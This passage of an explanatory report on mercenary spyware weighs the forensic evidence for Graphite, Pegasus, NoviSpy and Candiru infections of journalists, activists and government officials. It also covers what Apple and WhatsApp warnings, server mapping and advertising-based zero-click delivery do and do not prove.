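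Paragon had offered to help find out whether anyone had used Graphite against Cancellato. The Record reported that the committee's report did not mention this offer. Italy's intelligence coordination department said it had refused the offer because the check would have exposed its activities to Paragon. The committee said it had queried Paragon's databases directly, which it considered equivalent to the check. According to Amnesty International's *Italy* (2025), Paragon announced that it had cancelled Italy's contract over the refusal, but the Italian authorities denied that the company had acted alone in ending it.

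Prosecutors in Rome and Naples then commissioned their own examination. Specialists from the postal police, who investigate computer crime, worked with a group of university professors on the phones of seven people, according to Sky TG24's *Caso Paragon, pm* (2026). The prosecutors summarised the results on 5 March 2026. For the four people on whom both investigations had something definite to report, the results compare as follows:

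| Person | Phone | Citizen Lab, by June 2025 | Prosecutors' experts, by March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luca Casarini | Android | Infected on seven dates between 22 December 2024 and 31 January 2025 | Traces dated to 14 December 2024 |
| Giuseppe Caccia | Android | Infected on 23 December 2024 | Traces dated to 14 December 2024 |
| Francesco Cancellato | Android | No trace found | Traces dated to 14 December 2024 |
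| Ciro Pellegrino | iPhone | Targeted | No trace found |

The experts found their evidence in WhatsApp's databases on the three Android phones. FNSI's *Caso Paragon, depositata ai pm la consulenza* (2026) quotes the prosecutors' note, which describes interactions "compatible" with Meta's reports on how Graphite works. The three attacks took place one after another in the early hours of 14 December, and the experts thought they might belong to the same campaign. The earlier date does not contradict Citizen Lab's findings on Casarini and Caccia, because the spyware could have arrived on 14 December and left traces in the Android logs only on some later days.

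The prosecutors also had data from a Graphite server at AISI, Italy's domestic intelligence agency, a source that outside researchers almost never see. The data confirmed operations against Casarini and Caccia on the same night, so the spyware customer's records matched what the experts had inferred from the two phones. Two phones are a small sample, but few other forensic findings about spyware have been tested so directly.

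The same test did not settle who attacked Cancellato. The server showed no operation against him, and the prosecutors said that nothing so far tied AISI to the attack. Another Paragon customer may have attacked him that night, or the server's data may have been incomplete. Sandro Ruotolo, a member of the European Parliament, asked how one campaign could appear in the agency's database for two of its victims and not for the third. He called on the magistrates to put technical questions to Paragon (Fanpage.it, *Paragon, Ruotolo (Pd): “Confermata infiltrazione sul telefono di Cancellato”*). In June, Violante (2026) reported in *Spyware Graphite, Paragon non risponde alla magistratura italiana* that Paragon had not answered the requests the magistrates had sent to Israel.

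The government did not challenge the experts' technical work. The day before the results came out, Alfredo Mantovano, the undersecretary to the prime minister's office, said he was certain that the intelligence agencies had followed the law, according to Il Fatto Quotidiano's *Caso Paragon* (2026). In Cancellato's case, the AISI data are consistent with Mantovano's statement, but they do not show who attacked him.

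Citizen Lab wrote in *Italian Prosecutors Confirm Journalist Was Hacked with Paragon Spyware* (2026) that the Italian investigation validated its analysis of Cancellato's phone. But its June 2025 findings had relied on WhatsApp's warning for his case and listed no forensic evidence. The prosecutors were also more careful than the 2026 title suggests. They wrote of a "presumable" compromise, and later in the same note of an attempt at illegal access. The experts' work greatly strengthens the case that someone attacked Cancellato with Graphite, but it is less clear proof that the attack succeeded.

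In Pellegrino's case, a second examination did not support Citizen Lab's finding. The experts had his phone, according to Fanpage.it's *Caso Paragon, la procura conferma*, but found malware traces only on the three Android devices. This does not refute Citizen Lab, because the logs that contained ATTACKER1 may have expired before the experts copied the phone.

### Serbia, from "consistent with" to "high confidence"

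Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2023) described failed attacks on the phones of two members of Serbian civil society. The traces were consistent with techniques that Pegasus had used before, but Amnesty could not yet confirm which spyware was involved. Access Now and Citizen Lab examined both phones separately and agreed.

In a statement to The Guardian, reproduced in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *CSOs expose the targeting of Serbian pro-democracy activists with spyware*, NSO called the findings "inconclusive". That was fair at the time, since the investigators had said they could not identify the tool. Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025) recounts that Amnesty attributed both attacks to Pegasus in late 2024. The attribution partly answered NSO's objection, but it came from one of the laboratories that had done the original work.

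The 2026 cases began with warnings Apple sent that August. According to SHARE Foundation's *Students and Opposition Politicians Targeted by Spyware* (2026), 12 people came to the foundation after receiving one. SHARE also examined two other phones and found a new version of NoviSpy, an Android spyware first discovered in Serbia in 2024, which brought its total to at least 14 people. Citizen Lab wrote that all 14 had received Apple warnings, but SHARE handled the cases and gives a more specific breakdown.

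Someone must have the phone in hand to install NoviSpy, so it is not zero-click spyware. Police had confiscated one of the two phones when they brought its owner in for questioning. SHARE's total therefore includes at most 12 people whom zero-click spyware might have reached.

Only one of those 12 phones, the student activist's iPhone, had a published forensic confirmation in September. It was infected in December 2025 and January 2026. Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) grades the signs of Pegasus as high-confidence and does not rule out further infections. SHARE advised the owners of the other 11 to presume their phones were infected, which is sensible advice for someone deciding whether to keep using a phone but is not a forensic result.

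In October, Citizen Lab found with high confidence that Pegasus had infected the iPhone of Vladan Đokić, the Belgrade rector, at some point in 2026. In the other October case, Rade Bajić, a former prosecutor, had received an Apple warning on 13 August, but neither he nor Citizen Lab could establish with certainty whether anyone had hacked his phone, according to The Straits Times' *Two Serbian opposition figures targeted with spyware, research group says*. The Russian news outlet The Insider put the new total at 16 people or more. On these figures, investigators had confirmed Pegasus on two phones and NoviSpy on two, and the other 12 cases depended on Apple's warnings.

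About 20 minutes before Reuters published the news about Đokić, a pro-government tabloid released audio that it claimed was of him discussing his political ambitions, according to The Times of Israel. The tabloid did not explain where the audio came from, and Citizen Lab's finding does not connect it to the infection. The timing still invites suspicion because Pegasus can record through a phone's microphone.

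Officials responded to the Serbian reports with general denials. *Srbski študenti tarča izraelske vohunske opreme Pegasus* reports that Ana Brnabić, the speaker of parliament and a close ally of President Aleksandar Vučić, told the Financial Times that the students' claims were ridiculous and an attempt to influence the coming election. The interior ministry and NSO did not reply to Reuters about the October cases. None of them has challenged a particular trace or offered another explanation for it, so other laboratories have no technical objection to test.

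SHARE says that Citizen Lab and Amnesty independently confirmed its findings, but it describes Citizen Lab confirming the Pegasus case and Amnesty confirming a NoviSpy case. The finding about the student's iPhone therefore relies on one specialist laboratory working with the local group that brought it the phone. Citizen Lab's record with Pegasus makes the finding credible, but a second laboratory's examination of the same data could still be useful.

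Forensics can sometimes identify the operator as well. The 2024 version of NoviSpy sent stolen data to an internet address belonging to Serbia's Security Information Agency. Pegasus, however, sends data through relays that hide its destination. In European Western Balkans' *Surveillance scandal in Serbia* (2026), John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab said that the most reliable evidence of who ordered a Pegasus attack is on the customer's premises, where NSO says the system logs every use. He called for those logs to be preserved immediately for an independent investigation.

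## Infections of ministers, officials and diplomats

When someone hacks an official's phone, the official's own government can examine it, and outsiders depend on what that government chooses to publish, which is often a short statement with no technical detail. The public evidence about a minister's phone is therefore usually less detailed than the evidence about a journalist's phone that Citizen Lab has examined.

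### Listed numbers, attempts and infections

President Emmanuel Macron's phone number was on the list behind the media consortium's 2021 reports. That suggests someone may have been interested in him, but does not show that anyone attacked his phone. Some American officials were also on a list of potential targets. Reuters, excerpted in MacDailyNews' *U.S. State Department iPhones hacked with Israeli NSO Group spyware* (2021), cautioned that it was unclear whether attackers had always tried to hack the listed phones, or had succeeded.

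Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) treats a warning from Apple as a high-confidence indicator that someone was targeted, but Apple may send one after a failed attack. Only traces on the phone itself can confirm an infection.

On 28 July 2022, Agence Europe's *Pegasus spyware, European Commission does not want to say how many officials* (2022) described spying on the phone of Didier Reynders, then the European commissioner for justice, as proven. But three days earlier, Reynders had signed a letter stating that checks had not confirmed any infection of his devices.

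### American staff in Uganda

On 3 December 2021 Reuters reported, citing four unnamed people, that an unknown attacker had used NSO's spyware to hack the iPhones of at least nine State Department employees (carried in Dawn as *US State Department phones hacked with Israeli company spyware*, 2021). The employees worked either in Uganda or on matters concerning the country. The Associated Press, citing one unnamed person, put the number at 11, all of them in Uganda (Suderman, Tucker and Bajak, *NSO Group spyware used to hack State Department employees*, 2021).

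Bloomberg's *U.S. State Department Employee iPhones Reportedly Targeted by Spyware* (2021) noted that Apple had warned the victims but had not told them who made the spyware. NSO said it had no indication that its tools had been used in the attacks. The timing fits FORCEDENTRY, because the attacks took place before Apple blocked it with iOS 14.8 in September 2021. But the State Department declined to comment, so the public evidence for a Pegasus infection consisted of Apple's warnings and unnamed sources.

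NSO says its spyware can't work on phones with American numbers, which begin with +1. Engadget's *NSO spyware was reportedly used to target iPhones of US State Department* reports that the State Department employees were using local numbers. If so, NSO's safeguard did not protect Americans abroad who used local numbers.

### The count of 50 and the executive order of 2023

The US government later looked for other cases among its own staff. On 27 March 2023 a senior official told reporters that it had identified devices "confirmed or suspected to have been targeted", associated with 50 government personnel overseas in at least ten countries (White House, *Background Press Call on the President's Executive Order on Commercial Spyware*, 2023). The figure is not a count of infections, and the official did not say how many cases were only suspected. Until then, public reports had identified fewer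 than a dozen American diplomats as targets.

President Biden issued *Executive Order 14093* (2023) the same day. It banned American agencies from using commercial spyware that posed significant security risks to the US government, or a significant risk that a foreign government would misuse it. A product's use against activists, journalists or American officials counted against it. The order also applied to American spyware companies, so that foreign vendors could not avoid it by moving to the United States.

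The order required the heads of certain departments to judge each spyware product, rather than banning all of them. A vendor could try to remove the risk, for example by cancelling a customer's contract. The government did not plan to publish a list of banned products. When a reporter asked about the Drug Enforcement Administration's use of Paragon's Graphite, the official replied that agency heads would have to review any such activity.

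The order also gave victims no direct remedy. When the official was asked what it could do about an American Facebook employee hacked with Predator in Greece, he or she said that it regulated the US government's own use of spyware, and that export controls and diplomacy were the tools for abuses abroad. The order could discourage a vendor from serving a customer who attacked American diplomats, but it did not punish the customer.

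### Spain's prime minister and three of his ministers

On 2 May 2022 Spain's minister for the presidency, Félix Bolaños, announced that Pegasus had infected the phones of Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez and Defence Minister Margarita Robles. He relied on two reports by the National Cryptologic Centre, a state cybersecurity body. According to ElNacional.cat, the centre found two intrusions into Sánchez's phone in May 2021 and one into Robles's that June.

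The attackers took 2.6 gigabytes and a further 130 megabytes from Sánchez's phone, and nine megabytes from Robles's, according to government sources quoted by the Catalan newspaper Ara. Euronews (2022) instead reported a theft of more than 11 gigabytes. The amount of data taken is a poor measure of the harm, because one long video can take up more space than years of text messages. DW's *Spain says PM Sanchez' phone hacked with Pegasus* cites an El País report that the government did not know what information was stolen or how sensitive it was.

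Spain's findings are strong evidence that the phones were infected, although they come from the victims' own government rather than an independent laboratory. The government examined the phones only after Catalan and Basque politicians had accused its intelligence services of using Pegasus against them. By then almost a year had passed since the attacks, even though ministers had been given secure phones with encryption and intrusion detection.

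Further checks added Interior Minister Fernando Grande-Marlaska and Agriculture Minister Luis Planas to the case. *The National Court dismisses the 'Pegasus case' for the second time* (The Diplomat in Spain, 2026) describes all four phones as infected.

### Finnish diplomats and British offices

In January 2022 Finland's foreign ministry announced that Pegasus had infected the phones of staff posted to missions abroad, but it released few details. The ministry's *Ministry for Foreign Affairs has solved suspected espionage case* explains that the spyware got onto Apple and Android phones without any action by their users, which makes this an official account of a zero-click attack. The Record's *Finland says it found NSO's Pegasus spyware on diplomats' phones* dates the infections to 2021.

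Finland's foreign ministry knew when the spying took place but did not publish the dates. Matti Parviainen, its head of information security, would not tell AFP how many diplomats were affected or whether the ministry knew the attacker, according to The New Arab's *Finnish diplomats targeted by Pegasus spyware*. Finland's intelligence chief thought a state was probably responsible. The ministry stressed that its phones carried nothing above the lowest level of classified information, but conceded that unclassified information and the identity of its source could be diplomatically confidential.

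The evidence for the British cases is weaker. Citizen Lab's director, Deibert (2022), wrote in *UK Government Officials Infected with Pegasus* that the lab had seen several "suspected" infections within official British networks in 2020 and 2021. The title omits the word "suspected". One suspected infection, at the prime minister's office, 10 Downing Street, involved a Pegasus operator that Citizen Lab links to the United Arab Emirates. Others, at the Foreign Office, involved operators it links to the Emirates, India, Cyprus and Jordan.

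The University of Toronto's *Citizen Lab unearths spyware attacks against Catalan politicians, U.K. government*, citing The New Yorker, reports at least five hacks of Foreign Office phones between July 2020 and June 2021, and one infected device connected to the Downing Street network. Citizen Lab's Ron Deibert thought the Foreign Office devices might have been abroad using foreign SIM cards. His uncertainty suggests Citizen Lab had seen signs of infected devices on a network but had not examined the devices. Its observations do not show that anyone hacked the prime minister's own phone, or what information the attackers obtained.

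### The European Commission and Parliament

Apple warned Reynders on 24 November 2021 that Pegasus might have compromised his device, and other Commission staff received similar warnings that day. The Commission had been looking for Pegasus since July, after the media consortium's first reports. In their letter of 25 July 2022, Reynders and Johannes Hahn, the budget commissioner, wrote that checks before and after the warning had not confirmed an infection of their personal or work devices. Inspections of the other flagged devices did not confirm Apple's suspicions either.

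Several other checks did find indicators of compromise. The commissioners wrote that it was impossible to attribute these to a specific perpetrator with full certainty. Biselli and Meister, who reproduce the letter in *EU-Kommission bestätigt Hacking-Spuren auf Geräten*, concluded that attackers had probably hacked some of the devices. That is plausible, but the letter does not describe the traces, and a failed attack can also leave indicators. The public evidence supports at most an attempted attack on Reynders.

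The evidence is better for the infection of Stelios Kouloglou, a member of the European Parliament's spyware committee. Citizen Lab dated the infections of his iPhone to around 21 October 2022 and to 6 and 7 March 2023, according to ARY News' *European Parliament lawmaker targeted by Pegasus during spyware probe* (2026). The attackers used PWNYOURHOME, a zero-click exploit against Apple's smart home software, and the phone was running an outdated version of iOS.

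The dates may indicate what the attackers wanted. In October, Thanasis Koukakis, a Greek journalist already hacked with similar spyware, visited Kouloglou in hospital. In March, the committee was discussing the final draft of its report. But Citizen Lab found no conclusive link to the Greek authorities. Its main clue was an email address that the operator had also used against exiled Russian and Belarusian journalists in Europe. This suggests that the operator was a customer licensed to attack phones in several countries.

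### Warnings and reports from 2025 and 2026

Members of the German government and parliament began receiving spyware warnings from Apple on 29 October 2026. Der Spiegel reported that the recipients had travelled through Asia with Chancellor Friedrich Merz, in a delegation of ministry staff, lawmakers and journalists. Franziska Brantner, co-leader of the Green Party, was one of the lawmakers who came forward (Smalley, 2026, *Several German lawmakers and foreign policy staff received Apple warnings on spyware*). The trip may explain why the attacker chose these people, but it does not show who the attacker was.

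Euronews' *German MPs and ministers warned iPhones have been targeted by spyware* (2026) reports that the phones were targeted, and the evidence does not show that any were infected. Germany's information security agency, the BSI, told people who received the warnings to assume that their phones might be compromised. The agency did not know whether the warnings reflected infections or only attempts, according to Cybernews' *Mysterious iPhone malware puts German politicians on alert*.

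The Financial Times reported that the attackers had used a zero-click flaw and needed only a phone number. Officials thought the operation was almost certainly state-backed. Business Today's *iPhone spyware alert*, which relays that report, adds that nobody had identified the attackers or the spyware vendor, and that a government spokesman did not say whether Merz was a target. Apple sent the same round of warnings to people in 99 countries. Costin Raiu, a security researcher who checked several of the notices, said he had so far seen no signs of compromise in the logs (Smalley, *Apple warns users in 99 countries of mercenary spyware*, 2026).

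Apple also met Thai officials that November, after politicians in Thailand received warnings. A Thai minister pointed out that a warning does not necessarily mean a phone was compromised, according to Levytam (2026), in *Apple Meets With Thai Officials Over iPhone Spyware Alerts [Report]*.

In *Hidden Spyware Use in War May Be More Widespread Than We Realize*, Panagiotopoulos (2026) writes that American defence personnel in Israel discovered spyware on their phones, which prompted a report by the Defense Intelligence Agency. He does not name the spyware. He also lists at least 12 Armenian public figures and officials targeted with Pegasus between 2020 and 2022, but that total includes journalists and human rights defenders.

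Attackers can also reach a leader through someone else's phone. In June 2025 Israeli jets bombed a bunker where Iran's president was meeting senior officials, none of whom had brought a phone. According to The New York Times, Israel had found the meeting by hacking the phones of bodyguards waiting outside. The sources did not explain how Israel hacked the phones, so the case is not evidence of mercenary spyware. Panagiotopoulos cautions that outsiders cannot verify most wartime cases.

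### How the attacks came to light

Months or years could pass between an attack and its disclosure:

| Victims | Date of attack | Made public | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Foreign Office | July 2020 to June 2021 (suspected) | April 2022 | Citizen Lab's observations |
| Pedro Sánchez | May 2021 | May 2022 | State checks after complaints by Catalan and Basque politicians |
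| Margarita Robles | June 2021 | May 2022 | The same checks |
| US State Department staff | Before mid-September 2021 | December 2021 | Apple's warnings |
| Finnish diplomats | 2021 | January 2022 | An official inquiry; the ministry did not disclose the first clue |
| Stelios Kouloglou | October 2022 and March 2023 | July 2026 | Citizen Lab's examination |

These gaps can be longer than the time an attack went unnoticed. Citizen Lab, for example, told the British government about its suspicions in 2020 and 2021, long before telling the public. The gaps also don't show how long the spyware stayed on a phone. In Spain, traces of the attacks survived for almost a year until somebody looked for them, so a routine check could have detected the attacks sooner.

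In most of these cases the first known clue came from outside the state's own security service. Apple warned Reynders and the American, German and Thai officials. Citizen Lab identified the British and Greek cases. Spain's technicians found the traces themselves, but only after accusations from the government's political opponents. Finland may be an exception, and so may some of the 50 Americans, since the US government was searching for them.

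It is harder to tell how often attackers chose personal phones, because most public accounts do not specify who owned or managed the device. The Commission checked both personal and work devices, but the monitoring software it installed in September 2021 covered only work phones. An attack on an official's personal phone would therefore have been easier to miss, and the cases governments find may overrepresent the phones they manage.

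### What happened to the suspected customers

Spain's case went furthest because it reached a criminal court. Judge José Luis Calama opened an investigation in May 2022 and wanted to question NSO's chief executive in Israel. In July 2023 the court closed the case because Israel had not answered his request, according to The Times of Israel's *Spain closes probe into Pegasus spyware over Israel’s ‘complete lack of cooperation’*. Calama later reopened it, but Ara's *The courts will not investigate the spying on Pedro Sánchez with Pegasus* reports that four requests to Israel between 2022 and 2025 failed. In January 2026 he shelved the case again, without identifying a suspect.

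NSO may hold evidence that its customers lack. Polish prosecutors said in October 2026 that NSO alone had controlled the server module that infected phones for Poland's anti-corruption bureau (Smalley, *Spyware manufacturer had access to data harvested by former Polish government*, 2026). If NSO set up other customers' systems the same way, its records could help identify who attacked Sánchez's phone.

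In the Ugandan case, NSO promised to cut off the customer permanently and take legal action if it found that its tools had been used. Reuters could not identify the customer. In the British case, the four governments that Citizen Lab had linked to the operators did not immediately respond to questions. NSO called the allegations false and said they could not involve its products for "technological and contractual reasons", according to Newshub's *Watchdog warned UK government of Israeli spyware infections inside 10 Downing Street* (2022).

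The known penalties fell on parties other than the attacking governments. The United States blacklisted NSO on 4 November 2021, a month before the Ugandan hacks became public. Spain dismissed its own intelligence chief, Paz Esteban, as the Law Society of Ireland's *Spain's spy chief sacked over hacking of PM's phone* (2022) reports. A government that expects others to bear the penalties has little reason to avoid attacking foreign officials.

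### Why governments say little

The European Commission gave the clearest reason for silence when Reynders and Hahn wrote that publishing more would reveal its investigation methods to its adversaries. This is a real concern, but without more detail outsiders can't test the Commission's conclusion that Reynders's devices showed no infection.

Diplomacy is probably another reason governments say little about suspected infections. A British government spokesperson said only that it did not routinely comment on security matters. A fuller answer might have meant accusing the United Arab Emirates, India, Cyprus or Jordan, which all have working relations with Britain, on the basis of suspected infections. If the damage is uncertain, a government may prefer to complain in private or keep quiet.

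Many governments also buy spyware, and those that keep their own use secret are poorly placed to demand openness from others. According to Biselli and Meister, 14 of the European Union's 27 member states had been NSO customers by 2022. When the Commission asked Poland and Hungary about their use of Pegasus, both replied that it was a matter of national security outside EU law. The Commission answered that merely invoking national security was not enough.

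This leaves the public record incomplete and hard to correct. The American search found at least four times as many people as public reports had named, although its total included suspected cases. Few other governments have published a comparable figure, so nobody can tell whether American staff were unusually attractive targets or their government looked harder. Independent researchers do not fill the gap either. Deibert explained that Citizen Lab's mission is to study threats to civil society, so most of the state-on-state espionage it notices falls outside that mission, and it notifies the affected governments only in select cases.

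## What company warnings and network records show

Forensic laboratories examine phones one at a time, usually after the owner becomes suspicious. A company that runs a messaging service can search for an attack across all its accounts, and researchers who scan the internet can find the servers behind many attacks at once. These methods can reveal far more targets than phone forensics, but they usually give less detail about what happened to each one.

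### What a threat notification proves

Apple sends a threat notification when it detects activity consistent with a mercenary spyware attack on a particular user. It relies only on its own intelligence and investigations. Apple doesn't name the attacker or the country involved, and it won't explain what prompted a warning because spyware companies could use the explanation to avoid detection. A laboratory examining the phone therefore starts without knowing what Apple detected.

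Apple admits that its investigations never reach absolute certainty, but it calls its warnings "high-confidence alerts" that someone has been targeted. A warning doesn't necessarily mean the attack succeeded. Amnesty International's *Apple threat notifications* (2024) reports that forensic analyses have found spyware on the phones of many people Apple had warned, in countries including India, Serbia, Jordan and Armenia. These findings are a good reason to take the warnings seriously, but they don't show what share of warnings followed a successful attack, because not every recipient has their phone examined and old traces disappear.

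A warning can also arrive long after the attack. Apple warned the refugee campaigner David Yambio on 13 November 2024, but Citizen Lab found signs on his iPhone of an attempted infection five months earlier, on 13 June. Apple said it had blocked the attack in the first release of iOS 18, in September, so it knew the method about two months before it warned him. It may have needed that time to identify the targets.

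Even a late warning can start an investigation. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab, quoted in The Indian Express' *Apple sends new batch of spyware alerts to iPhone users*, said that some recipients seek help, which often uncovers many more cases. He credited Apple's warnings with exposing Poland's election spyware scandal.

### Why a count of countries is not a count of people

On 13 August 2026 Apple sent warnings to users in 110 countries. Mynavi News' *Appleの「スパイウェア警告」とは何か？* (2026) gives figures for two earlier rounds. The Record reported the figure for the round that reached German politicians that autumn.

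| Round of warnings | Countries |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | 92 |
| April 2025 | 100 |
| August 2026 | 110 |
| Autumn 2026 | 99 |

A country is added to the list if even one person there is warned, so the August figure means only that Apple warned at least 110 people. Apple doesn't publish the total number of recipients or the number in each country. The Indian Express wrote that the August round went to "hundreds of customers", which is plausible but not an official count.

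The rise from 92 to 110 does not prove that attacks became more common, because Apple may have become better at detecting them, as Mynavi News suggests. For example, after recognising a new pattern of attack, Apple could search older records for it and warn everyone it found at the same time. The warnings have also become harder to miss, so more people may report one even if Apple sends no more than before. Since 2026 they have appeared on the iPhone's lock screen and in its settings, whereas recipients could overlook the earlier emails or mistake them for spam.

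The public record probably also over-represents iPhone users. According to The Indian Express, Android users are less likely to receive a warning because Android's security is more fragmented. Google warns users too, but some of its most detailed evidence concerns exploits rather than the people targeted. The Hacker News' *Intellexa Leaks Reveal Zero-Days and Ads-Based Vector for Predator Spyware Delivery* (2025) lists 15 zero-days that Google has linked to Intellexa. The list is strong evidence of Intellexa's abilities, but it doesn't show how many people the company's customers attacked.

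### What WhatsApp can see

An attack sent through WhatsApp has to pass through the company's system. WhatsApp can't read the encrypted messages, but it knows which accounts contacted each other, and it can change its servers or app to block an attack.

WhatsApp has publicly reported about 1,400 devices targeted in the 2019 zero-click attacks by NSO's customers and about 90 account holders targeted in the 2025 Graphite case, which was also zero-click. The lower figure does not show that such attacks became rarer, because the campaigns involved different vendors with different customers, and each figure includes only the targets that WhatsApp identified. Citizen Lab thinks the 90 are probably a fraction of all the people targeted with Graphite.

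The 2025 warnings were more useful to investigators than Apple's because WhatsApp named Paragon, so a laboratory could look for traces of one particular product. Not all warnings from Meta are so specific. In February 2024, Meta told Luca Casarini, one of the Italians later warned about Graphite, that a sophisticated hacker might be interested in his Facebook account, but that it did not believe anyone had compromised the account. Citizen Lab thinks that warning probably concerned a different surveillance tool.

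### From one web domain to a working exploit

Citizen Lab started with the single web domain in the tip it received and built the map of Paragon's servers that helped WhatsApp find the Graphite attack. The domain led to a server with several unusual certificates. A certificate is a small file that a server uses to prove its identity when a device opens an encrypted connection. A recognised authority normally issues certificates, but this server's operator had made these itself, leaving out some of the usual information and naming them in a distinctive style.

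Citizen Lab turned these oddities into a search pattern, which researchers call a fingerprint. It then searched the records of Censys, a company that scans the internet and stores the certificates it finds. It found 150 matching certificates, about half of them still in use. Most of the servers were rented from cloud companies. These servers were probably the outer layer of the spyware network, because Citizen Lab expected infected phones to contact them.

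Two of the servers had also presented a different kind of certificate. A search for that kind turned up a second group of servers, many of them on connections from local telecoms companies. A government agency that runs spyware from its own offices would have a connection like that. Each suspected customer had a codename, which outside Israel began with the same letter as the country. The Canadian one was "cap", the Danish one "drt" and the Cypriot one "cag".

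Several of the network's Israeli addresses had once displayed a page titled "Paragon", and a related certificate from November 2019 gave its organisation as "Graphite". Citizen Lab called this strong circumstantial evidence linking the network to Paragon. It suspected that the attackers were using WhatsApp, so it gave its map of the network to Meta.

Meta said the details were pivotal to an investigation already under way. WhatsApp then found the live zero-click exploit, blocked it and attributed it to Paragon. It later confirmed that it also linked Paragon to the trace Citizen Lab had found on phones in Italy.

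The servers, WhatsApp's investigation and the logs on the phones therefore all pointed to Paragon. This evidence was not fully independent, because WhatsApp had used Citizen Lab's map. But an error in the map would not explain why WhatsApp found a live exploit, or why phones belonging to people it warned contained traces of spyware. Paragon told Citizen Lab that a summary of the findings contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify any.

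The map is much weaker evidence about individual customers. The suspected Canadian customer's connection was registered to a client called "Integrated Communications". Citizen Lab found five other registrations under that name, all in Ontario, including one at the address of the Ontario Provincial Police headquarters. This makes the force a possible customer, but the link depends on a shared name in a register of internet addresses. A scan can also miss customers who hide their servers, and it can't show how many people each customer attacked.

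Server maps and company records may become more important as spyware gets harder to find on phones. Graphite loads into legitimate apps instead of running as a separate program, so it leaves fewer obvious traces for a laboratory to find. But app developers collect crash reports and other diagnostic data, and Citizen Lab points out that when spyware hides in several apps, several companies have a chance to notice it. Citizen Lab found signs that Graphite had entered two other apps on one Italian phone, and passed the details to the developers of one of those apps.

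### How an advert can find one person

Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* (2026) describes how Discover-Tech, which presented itself as an ordinary advertising business, gave spyware companies a way to use online adverts against chosen targets. It is harder to avoid every website and app that carries adverts than to avoid a particular messaging app.

Websites and apps often sell advertising space in an automatic auction that takes less than a second while the page loads. The seller sends potential buyers a description of the device, which can include its location, internet address and advertising ID, a number that lets advertisers recognise the same phone in different apps. Buyers then bid, and the winner's advert appears.

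The description does not normally include the owner's name, but the advertising ID can be almost as useful. If the phone with that ID is at one address every night and at a newspaper's office every day, its owner probably works there. A company doesn't have to win an auction to collect this information, as Arielle Garcia of the advertising watchdog Check My Ads told CPJ, a press freedom organisation.

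Adverts can also help to track one person. Researchers at the University of Washington bought a grid of adverts, all aimed at the same advertising ID but each at a different location. The advert that appeared revealed the phone's location to within about eight metres if its owner stayed there for about five minutes. The owner did not have to click on anything.

Discover-Tech's customers could connect some of these profiles to phone numbers. Smalley (2026), in *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say*, reports that a group the researchers call Dark Cartographer used the company's software to exploit weaknesses at mobile carriers and match advertising IDs with phone numbers. An operator who knew a target's number could then find the advertising ID needed to send adverts to that person.

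### One advert, two different replies

Discover-Tech's customers chose their victims on its Controlium platform. Clubic's *Derrière cette société certifiée par Google se cachait une machine* explains that they could select a device by its advertising ID, internet address or a browser cookie. Many of the adverts contained a short script that contacted a Discover-Tech server as soon as the advert loaded. The server sent nothing back to most people, although the advert still collected their cookies and internet address. If the person was a chosen target, the server replied with code that began the infection. The advert could load in the background, so the target might never see it.

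This arrangement made the attack hard to detect. Smalley reports that Discover-Tech avoided giving malicious code, or even a link to it, to the companies that displayed its adverts. A company that inspected an advert would probably have found only a script that contacted a server, which is common in online advertising.

Discover-Tech's sales records suggest that it won about 442 million auctions on one of its platforms between March and June 2026 without recording a single purchase or app installation, according to Clubic. A genuine advertiser would be unlikely to keep paying for ads that produced no results. Google and IAB Europe, an advertising industry association, both had Discover-Tech on their lists of approved companies. They removed it after the researchers' investigation, and several other advertising companies also stopped working with it.

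Citizen Lab's report was the first public technical evidence that adverts had infected anyone with zero-click spyware, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Predator Spyware Maker Intellexa Evades Sanctions, New Victims Identified* had already described leaked documents about a similar system from Intellexa.

### The 45 devices at Al Jazeera

That evidence came from Al Jazeera, which gave Citizen Lab its network logs. The logs record which servers a device contacted and when. According to Clubic, they show a device contacting Discover-Tech, which meant an advert was loading. The device then contacted a server that assessed whether it was suitable for attack, and finally a command server, which sends instructions to spyware. Citizen Lab also obtained a file from a Windows computer and identified it, with high confidence, as a recent version of Candiru's spyware.

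News reports disagree about how many devices Candiru's spyware infected. Daily Sabah's *Israeli firm used online ads to run vast spy operation* reports that it compromised 45 Windows devices between 2024 and 2025, and that Citizen Lab confirmed this from the logs. Clubic writes that the attackers targeted at least 45 devices. 24 Chasa's *Израелска компания ползвала реклами за шпионаж в 200 000 сайта*, relaying Politico, reports that they targeted 45 and infected some of them. The reports may differ because a device that got no further than the assessment server could have been targeted but not infected.

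Daily Sabah's account is the most specific, and Citizen Lab wrote in its summary that devices at Al Jazeera were "targeted and infected", so 45 is the best available figure for infections. That figure is less certain than the finding that the adverts delivered spyware.

None of the 45 was a phone, so attacks on phones are unconfirmed. They are plausible, though, because Discover-Tech's adverts ran in phone apps, and ITPro reports that Controlium had links to Bindecy, an Israeli company that specialises in zero-click exploits for phones.

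### Millions of adverts, few known infections

The other figures in the case are much larger, and they measure different things:

| What the researchers counted | Number | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Discover-Tech's bid records over four months | About 4 billion | The company tried to buy advertising space |
| Websites and apps | Nearly 200,000 | Its adverts appeared there |
| Devices that adverts directed to Candiru's servers | Millions | Candiru could probably track or assess them |
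| Devices at Al Jazeera | 45 | Reported infections |

Daily Sabah gives more than 120,000 websites and 75,000 apps, though some reports describe the 200,000 as websites alone. Confiant, which investigated alongside Citizen Lab, estimated that Discover-Tech showed at least 10 million adverts a day and found that the adverts it could tie to Candiru were a tiny fraction of the total.

Citizen Lab found that the adverts had reached people on the networks of NATO, the European Commission, the United Nations, more than a dozen national governments, and the chip companies Nvidia, Broadcom and Micron. Confiant added the Pentagon, the International Criminal Court and others. Researchers can often tell from a device's internet address which organisation's network it was using. But the device could have been a visitor's phone on the office Wi-Fi, and an advert on its screen does not prove that anyone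 had chosen it for infection. A company that shows 10 million adverts a day will reach many large organisations by chance.

Citizen Lab's evidence, as Smalley and Daily Sabah describe it, concerns devices on the networks of NATO and the EU institutions. 24 Chasa instead describes the adverts as appearing on the organisations' official websites. That would be a different finding, because anyone can visit those websites.

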